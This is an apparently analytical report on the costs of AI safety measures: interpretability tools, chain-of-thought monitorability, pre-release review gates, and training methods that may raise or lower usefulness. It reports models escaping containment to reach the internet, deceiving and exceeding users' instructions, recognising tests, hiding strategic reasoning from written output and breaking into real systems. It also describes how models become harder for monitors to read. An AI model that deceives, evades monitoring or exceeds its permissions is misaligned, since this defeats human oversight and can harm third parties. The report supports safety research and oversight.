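To measure how much the autoencoder missed, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a loss equivalent to about a year's delay.

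The same autoencoder scores much better on another common measure, recovering 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 loses when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. But zeroing a whole layer hurts performance so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute measure gives a worse result because the last small improvements in prediction take the most compute. If prediction error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.05), for example, an error only 12% higher is equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the compute.

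Developers don't have to accept the tenfold penalty, because customers can keep using the original model while researchers study it with the autoencoder. The figure is better read as a sign of how much information the autoencoder leaves out, and researchers can't see in the latents what GPT-4 does with that information.

A bigger autoencoder misses less, but the compute needed to train it rises quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for *n* latents grew roughly as n^0.65. The compute per token grows in proportion to *n*, so total compute grows as n^1.65. Ten times as many latents therefore take about 45 times the compute. Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

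Some of the waste has been easier to remove. Many latents in large autoencoders stop responding to anything during training. An earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents had only 12 million still working, while the GPT-4 autoencoder lost only 7% of its latents. Later tools traced how concepts in one layer of a commercial model influence those in another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools still don't fully explain what determines which earlier words a model attends to, and that they have to analyze one prompt at a time to give a clear picture.

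### Training a readable model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to avoid the tangle altogether. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one part of a network influences another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is non-zero, so each part connects to nearly every other. The researchers trained models with far fewer non-zero weights, as few as one in a thousand. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on.

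The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the matching circuit in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

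The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text to determine how many brackets should close a list. Once the researchers understood this, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

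Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that this kind of readable model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. If only one weight in a thousand is non-zero, a model with ten million non-zero weights has ten billion positions, and ordinary software multiplies all the zeros too.

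| Growth in effective compute per year | Delay at 100 times the compute | Delay at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 34 months | 52 months |
| 10-fold | 24 months | 36 months |
| 50-fold | 14 months | 21 months |

The top row may be the most realistic, because a design that suits the hardware so badly won't benefit from all the progress made on competing designs. Even these delays may be underestimates, because the inefficiency was measured on toy models and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think better software and training methods could reduce the inefficiency considerably, but they don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

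They would therefore use readable models for research, and hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. At 100 to 1,000 times that, a readable equivalent would need between slightly more compute than GPT-4 and about 15 times as much. Few organisations could justify that expense for research on a model only as capable as one from 2020.

Reading the model also takes labour, about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits the team studied by hand. At that rate, a million equally simple behaviours would take 4,000 years of work, so people would need AI to do most of the reading. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is mildly encouraging. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in small sparse models can be explained one at a time, which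 wasn't true of dense models.

Concept-based language models are a less drastic way to make a model readable. Such a model has to express part of its calculation as scores for named concepts, such as "legal language", and base its predictions on those scores. A person can then see which concepts led to an answer and switch one off. If the model can use only named concepts, its predictions get worse to the extent that the list leaves out useful information. A developer can add an unlabelled channel to carry that information, but the more the model relies on it, the less a person can learn from reading the concepts.

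### The monitorability tax

Most reasoning models already write out a readable chain of thought before answering. Another model can check this text for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this works much better than checking only actions and answers, and introduces the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep this monitoring effective.

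OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It then varied how long the models reasoned and compared them at equal capability. It measured monitorability by multiplying how often a monitor flags the target behaviour when it is present by how often it flags nothing when the behaviour is absent. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

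A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger network can do more computation in its activations before it writes anything.

The compute factor depends on which models are being swapped. Running a model takes compute roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the number of tokens it writes. If a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute goes equally into size and data, the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Suppose, as an invented example, that the small model has to write 30 times as much to match the large one. Its running cost is then

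30 / 10 = 3 times as high

The company would have gotten better answers by using that tripled budget to let the large model reason for three times as long. OpenAI found that this loss of capability was small compared with the gain in monitorability.

The swap needn't delay a release, because the small model takes only 1% as much pretraining compute as the large one. Customers might wait longer for each answer, though, and OpenAI didn't compare waiting times. More seriously, the swap only replaces a large model running at low effort. On problems that push the large model to its limit, a smaller one may be unable to match it however long it reasons. The estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

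OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about its answer and reading the reasoning it wrote in response. This improved monitoring, and a developer would pay for it only when something looked suspicious. If one answer in a hundred prompted a follow-up as long as the original, running costs would rise by 1%.

### Why written reasoning may become more expensive to keep

The monitorability tax was modest in 2025 because models still needed to write down most of their difficult reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several organisations, had already warned that this might not last. They called monitorability a fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

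The early signs were good. In a 2025 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did little harm in two frontier training runs. In March 2026, it reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their written reasoning should contain, and that further post-training made them worse.

By November the outlook had changed. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this kind of control. They also found that models that predict text better, or that have certain changes to their architecture, can solve more problems without writing anything down. Neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but they concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

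The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has seen the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

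This makes readable reasoning a different kind of competitive disadvantage. Better prediction is the whole purpose of pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the side effect without giving up one of its main sources of progress. Suppose a company would trust only models trained with a tenth of today's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company would start a year behind its rivals and, if its limit never moved, fall another year behind every year. Refusing a new architecture that made training three times as efficient would set the company back less, by just under six months.

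Developers would give up less competitiveness if they could restore readability after training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows, and needs no human labels or monitor. The stage improved monitoring of all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also helped with models they hadn't altered. A short additional stage would reduce competitiveness far less than using a smaller model, but these were test models, and it's unclear whether the method would work on one that can solve hard problems without writing much.

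To keep reasoning readable, developers also generally try not to score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, since the model might learn to write whatever scores well. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both scored it by accident. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that its own mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. Avoiding such mistakes takes little compute, but someone has to check every scoring system in a very large training process.

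OpenAI's tests also found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which quotes those results, argues that the company has no promising backup and that its current approach will very probably become inadequate within a year. That is one commentator's forecast, but it explains why the other two ways of reading a model matter even at their present cost.

### Whether anyone can fully understand a model

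A complete understanding of a model might justify high costs, since it could rule out hidden goals. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, no longer expects anyone to achieve such an understanding. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He thinks models are too complicated and messy for researchers ever to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees.

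Nanda would settle for partial understanding that is useful now. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods and praised probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one property in a model's activations. A typical probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. At GPT-3's width, a probe consists of 12,289 learned numbers, while an autoencoder with 16 million latents has about 390 billion. A probe therefore adds practically nothing to the cost of running a model. But it can find only what its makers trained it to look for, so it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

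*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team has reorganised its work around this view. The team now picks problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that those measurements will gradually push out the search for understanding. Examining a model's internals takes more work than simpler methods. If both are judged by the same test, researchers will keep whichever scores better, whether or not it explains anything. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score. One can add that basic science can rarely be justified in advance, since Newton could hardly have listed the uses of mechanics before working it out.

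The bracket-counting circuit is a small piece of evidence for the ambitious approach. Because the researchers understood the whole mechanism, they could predict that long lists would cause a failure they hadn't yet seen, and the failure turned up in ordinary models too. A probe for correct brackets wouldn't have revealed that long lists were the problem.

Nanda's doubts, however, are about much larger models, where the ambitious side has fewer results. Even Gao, Rajaram and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully with their method. They also raise the possibility that capable models do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. If so, more compute wouldn't produce a full explanation, and a rule requiring one before release would amount to banning their release.

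The researchers suggest a compromise. A developer could train a sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with a translator between them at each layer, and restrict the sparse model to a narrow but important subject such as deception. Customers would keep using the dense model, so they would lose no capability, and the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in cost would apply only to a small model. In an early test, the researchers altered a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a small dense model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Deception is a much less clear-cut subject than punctuation, and a sparse model that covered it might be neither small nor easy to read.

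## How much delay do interpretability checks before release add?

An interpretability gate is a rule that bars a developer from releasing or using a model until the model passes checks of its internals. The delay depends on how long the checks take and, even more, on what work has to stop during them. If only customers have to wait, a four-week check keeps products four weeks behind where they would otherwise be. If work on the next model stops too, a company that makes three models a year can lose up to twelve weeks of development time every year.

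### Where a developer could put the gate

Requiring interpretability checks before public release delays only customers' access to a new model. During the checks, staff can use the model and other teams can start on its successor. The checks protect the public from a hidden flaw, but not the company, which may already be running the model on its own computers.

A gate before internal use covers that gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Once staff are using it, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. With a gate at this stage, researchers have to keep working with the previous model until the new one passes.

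A developer could also pause training partway and check the unfinished model before continuing. This might catch a bad tendency before further training strengthens it, but it takes expensive chips away from training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An interpretability check could become part of that documentation.

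### A four-week check on three models a year

Suppose a company releases a model about every 17 weeks, and each one has to pass a check that takes *d* weeks. Let *s* be the share of that time by which the check sets back work on the next model. The release of the *n*th model is then late by

d + (n − 1) × s × d

With *d* at four weeks, the delays are as follows.

| Share of the check that holds up the next model (*s*) | 1st model | 3rd model (one year) | 6th model (two years) | 9th model (three years) |
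|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Half | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| All | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks | 36 weeks |

In the top row, the checks delay only public release. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a constant four-week delay is equivalent to needing about 1.2 times the compute, which a leading company could absorb. In the bottom row, the time between models grows from 17 weeks to 21, and the company falls well behind the best open-weight models after about two years. That row is an upper limit, because engineers can prepare data and test new algorithms while they wait.

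For a gate before internal use, *s* depends on how much the new model would have helped. If researchers work *x* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

s = 1 − 1/x

If AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, each four-week check delays progress by about five days, which adds up to two weeks a year. If AI doubles the speed of research, each check delays progress by two weeks, or six weeks over a year. The delay therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a hidden flaw in an internal model could do the most harm.

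These figures assume that every model passes. If one in ten fails and needs eight weeks of repairs and a second four-week check, the average delay rises only from 4 weeks to 5.2. But a model that fails is 16 weeks late, which is almost a full release cycle and long enough for a company to lose a lead of a month or two.

### What companies check before they release a model

Anthropic reports many of its checks in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. According to the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers examined the model's internals before release and found signs that it recognised artificial test scenarios. These signs had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, but Anthropic still released the model.

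The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review before staff could widely use an early version. Three reviews of that length would add at most three days a year. Interpretability work on the same model found strategic reasoning that didn't appear in the model's written output, sometimes in support of actions its developers didn't want. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, not because of these findings.

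Later events suggest that finding a problem isn't enough. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. To block a release because of them, a gate would have needed a limit, set in advance, on how strong such tendencies could be.

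Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the process. People disagree about how firmly the company has committed to such reviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company has dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that a newer Anthropic framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

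OpenAI's models must pass a review at each stage before moving to the next, but the tests that 日本時事新聞 describes mostly examine behaviour. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it evades security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see what it does. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model, partly from its written reasoning. Before public release, outside testers examine the most capable models. Requiring models to pass an interpretability check as well would add another step to a process that already takes time.

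### Delays for other safety reasons

No one has published a measurement of how long an interpretability check before release has delayed a frontier model. The closest comparison is the delays that companies accepted in 2026 for other safety reasons. Those delays show how long a company will wait, but not how long it takes to inspect a model's internals.

| What the company delayed | Reason | Length |
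|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger containment and monitoring | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | More evidence of alignment needed | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | Cancelled, with a successor in November |
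| General release of a Mythos-class model by Anthropic | Hacking ability | About two months, from April to June |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August measures. Models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra might reach OpenAI's highest risk category for hacking. OpenAI wrote that it would run smaller training experiments before starting the largest run. This is close to making the largest run conditional on safety evidence, although the evidence OpenAI wanted was about alignment in general.

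Most of the delay in OpenAI's September training pause came after the work had been stopped. A model working on a search exercise had found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then spent eleven days finding the cause and adding two independent barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environment the company now uses, which it has tested by having its strongest models try to escape.

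Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, slightly less than one four-week check. They stopped different parts of the company's work, so they probably delayed its models by less than 25 days. OpenAI's continuing precautions may matter more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra compute they require at 20% and predicts longer release cycles. At tenfold growth a year, 20% more compute is equivalent to a delay of about four weeks.

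GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that failed a safety check. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for.

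Customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra, at most two months after the planned launch. OpenAI cancelled that launch even though its lead over Anthropic in September was only one to two months of progress, and the cancellation could have erased it. The decision must have been easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a leading product to sell.

In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos among safety decisions that were very costly to the company. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

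### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) is the best-known argument for examining a model's internals before release. It compares testing a model for deception by watching its behaviour to finding a terrorist by asking people whether they are one. The answers may reveal something, but deceit would make them unreliable.

Amodei wants a "brain scan" of AI models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including dishonesty, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. He expects such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models.

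Two rounds of treatment would need three scans, which would take twelve weeks at four weeks each, plus the time for retraining. Each round also risks making the problem undetectable by the scan without removing it, so developers might want to keep one test that they never train against.

The larger delay would come from waiting for the scan to be developed. The essay sets Anthropic a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bets strongly that a sophisticated and reliable scan will be possible within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. A company that refused to release such a system without a mature scan might therefore wait three years or more, while its rivals' effective compute grew a thousandfold.

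Amodei wants democracies to use export controls on chips to gain a lead of one or two years over China, then spend part of it on interpretability. He doesn't propose that a company do this alone. In 2025, he also opposed a law mandating interpretability scans, because the methods were too new for anyone to specify what it should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, including any use of interpretability.

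As of December 2026, the 2027 goal still looks distant. In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but that even a small one might contain a billion, which would put the share found at about 3%. Tools have improved since then, but Nanda has given up on complete understanding, and an outside review found large gaps in Anthropic's evidence about its own models.

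### What a gate would have to find

That review came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

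Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

If limited ability is the main reason to trust today's models, a gate for more capable ones would need to show that a model able to cause a catastrophe has no inclination to do so. The Anthropic report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A useful gate would have to catch both kinds of misalignment, even in a model that suspects it is being tested.

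Finding the right circumstances can be harder than finding the time. In a security test by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the behaviour about 90% of the time, because

1 − (34/43)^10 = 0.90

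Anyone who had thought to run the same test could have found it in an afternoon. But if a behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Interpretability would help most here if it could detect the underlying tendency in ordinary conversations, without the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. A probe could do that only for tendencies its makers had thought of.

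A pass from an unreliable check doesn't prove much. Suppose 5% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and the check catches half of them while wrongly failing 5% of sound models. The chance that a model is flawed after it passes is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 2.7%

The check has roughly halved the risk. Whether that is worth four weeks depends on how bad the flaw is. If every failed check leads to eight weeks of repairs and a second check, the average delay is 4.9 weeks per release, and the process stops a flawed model once in every 40 releases. It is worth the delay if releasing a flawed model would do more damage than a delay of 195 weeks (almost four years).

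A company that counts only its own losses might decide that few flaws are serious enough to justify delaying a release. A catastrophe would do far more harm, but mostly to other people, so the company has less reason to wait than the public does.

### Automating the checks

A one-day check with the same error rates breaks even at a much smaller loss, equivalent to about 29 weeks, so even a weak check can be worth running if it adds little delay. This is the best argument for interpretability gates given the current state of the science, and AI already does much of the reading they would require.

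After the break-ins during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If people had spent two minutes on each, the review would have taken about 150 years of full-time work. Anthropic published the result within six weeks of disclosing the first incidents.

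Automation can speed up the inspection of a model's internals as well as records of its behaviour. OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A check like this runs while the model works, so nobody has to wait for it unless it finds something. However, it can't prevent the first harmful action as reliably as a gate can, because the model is already in use.

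A fast check can miss important evidence. Anthropic's earlier, hurried search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. The company found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Automated checks can also all miss the same problems if one model, or several from the same family, does all the reading. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but can't replace an independent opinion.

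Outside reviews have been much slower. The METR review of misalignment appeared 14 weeks after the mid-July date it assessed, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took 16 weeks. The latter agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had likewise assessed models already on sale.

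If a release had to wait for reviews like these, the delay would use up all of a leading company's advantage over open-weight models. Reviewers could start sooner, since much of those 14 to 16 weeks passed before Anthropic had published its own report, but they would need access to the model and its training records during development. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have that access. After engaging them, Anthropic announced a policy on independent evaluators, and they expect future reviews under that policy to have different terms.

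## Can making an AI safer also make it more useful?

Holding back a model for inspection delays its release, but some safety measures could make the product better or easier to sell. A measure has a negative alignment tax if it makes an AI more useful by enough to outweigh the measure's drawbacks. The best-known example is training on human feedback, which made language models better behaved and far more popular. But experiments that isolate the safety part of training usually find that it makes models less useful, and none of the proposed safe designs has shown a gain in usefulness in its full form.

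### How safety could pay for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post by the alignment research company AE Studio, argues that the enormous sums driving companies towards more powerful AI would also push them to adopt a safety method if it made AI more capable. In the best imaginable case, a method would eliminate existential risk and improve AI so much that no developer could compete without it.

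Making an AI safer might also improve the product itself. AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the post-training method based on human comparisons that was used for InstructGPT. RLHF made GPT-4 much more useful and also less likely to help with something dangerous.

Safety could also open new markets. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* presents alignment research as a competitive advantage, and the company now offers its work to American defence and intelligence agencies, which need predictable models. Suppose safety work makes a model worth 5% less to each customer but lets 10% more customers use it. Revenue then rises by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045).

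Finally, a method invented for safety may work better for unrelated reasons, as step-level reward models did in mathematics.

A closely related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align powerful future AI and also raise its profits within three to twelve months. The research assistant Elicit, for example, breaks a literature review into small steps that users can check. Users' reputations depend on the results, so transparent reasoning is a large part of what they pay for. Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, so advocates want researchers to find and publicise more. Governments and the public can also create windfalls by penalising careless products or rewarding safe ones, as car buyers did with Volvo.

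*alignment can be the clean energy of ai* adds that an alignment tax can shrink with investment, just as the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30. It also lists ten papers as examples of alignment improving performance, but one of them is titled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, so that paper presumably starts from a case where alignment reduced performance.

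### Safer than what?

Several readers of AE Studio's post objected to comparing a model trained with human feedback to one trained without it. A company that wanted an unsafe product could also use human feedback and tell its raters to ignore harm. One reader doubted that this would make the model less capable. If it wouldn't, only the training for helpfulness makes a model more competitive, and training for harmlessness is still a disadvantage. AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to say that a whole technique makes models more competitive, but expected researchers to find methods that even a greedy company would have to adopt.

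There is also a mathematical reason to expect a tax. An AI restricted to safe actions can't beat an equally capable AI that may do anything, just as the best tool can't beat the best agent. But this argument applies only to equally capable systems, so a safety method can still have a negative tax if it produces a more capable system. AE Studio's approach might do this. It would make the interests of others part of the AI's own goals, and AE Studio suspects that many social skills depend on having such goals.

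Even then, safe AI might not be built first. Another reader pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave the easiest dangerous AI easier to build than the easiest safe one.

### What human feedback did for early models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. If both models learned from the same amount of text, the larger one took about 135 times as much compute to train. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an increase of that size takes about two years.

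That figure measures how well the models did what people asked, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. The full-sized InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but only 71% when GPT-3 was first given a few examples of good answers. So a prompt that shows the model what people want can provide some of the benefit.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to align language models using only a prompt. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request. Small models typically did worse on language and coding tests with this prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the largest did about as well as without it.

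Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then trained models of different sizes on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models lost a lot of ability, as measured by their average score on seven tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they had to answer without examples, and scored about the same when the prompt included some. This again suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use instead of adding new ones. Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from small models, which in this case would have exaggerated the tax. (Canale's warning was the opposite, that small models can make the burden look too light.)

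They concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training. But their baseline in these tests had received no feedback training, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of training for harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict. A reward model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although larger reward models trained on both did better.

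### Adding good examples to pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a method applied much earlier, during pretraining. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AIs that misbehave, so they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well.

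The researchers then gave the models thousands of two-option questions. One asks an AI designing its successor whether the successor should be loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. On questions for which they had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after ordinary post-training.

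| When training included the good examples | Average on seven ability tests | Easy science questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 85% | 53% |
| Throughout | 45% | 74% | 51% |
| In the last tenth | 47% | 83% | 47% |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47% | 83% | 47% |

On these figures the tax is small but not zero. The extra stage adds only a billion tokens to a training run of about 550 billion, so it takes negligible compute if a developer already has the documents. Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each kind, so some of the two- to four-point loss may be due to chance. They also point out that their models are far behind the frontier, and that choosing between two written options is a much simpler test than real work.

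### Reasoning models that got worse

Safety training can do far more damage to models that reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one preceded by short, fixed reasoning and the other by a long chain of thought.

| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
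|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

About ten minutes of training on the short refusals erased more than the model had gained from learning to reason. Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points on graduate-level science questions after the same training. When trained on the long refusals instead, one of them lost eight points and didn't become any safer.

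Much of this loss seems avoidable. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the safety examples lowered accuracy because another model or a person had written them in an unfamiliar style. They had the model reword the examples before training on them, and discarded rewordings that were rambling or included comments on the task. For a smaller version of s1.1, training on the original short refusals cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the reworded ones cut it only to 48.7%, and the model was almost as safe. Across three sets of safety examples, accuracy still fell by 9 to 16 percentage points after rewording.

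Another approach is to change the training steps. Each step moves the model's weights in some direction. If *s* is the direction that most improves safety and *r* the one that most improves reasoning, their dot product *s* · *r* is negative when the two conflict. The developer can then replace *s* with

s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) × r

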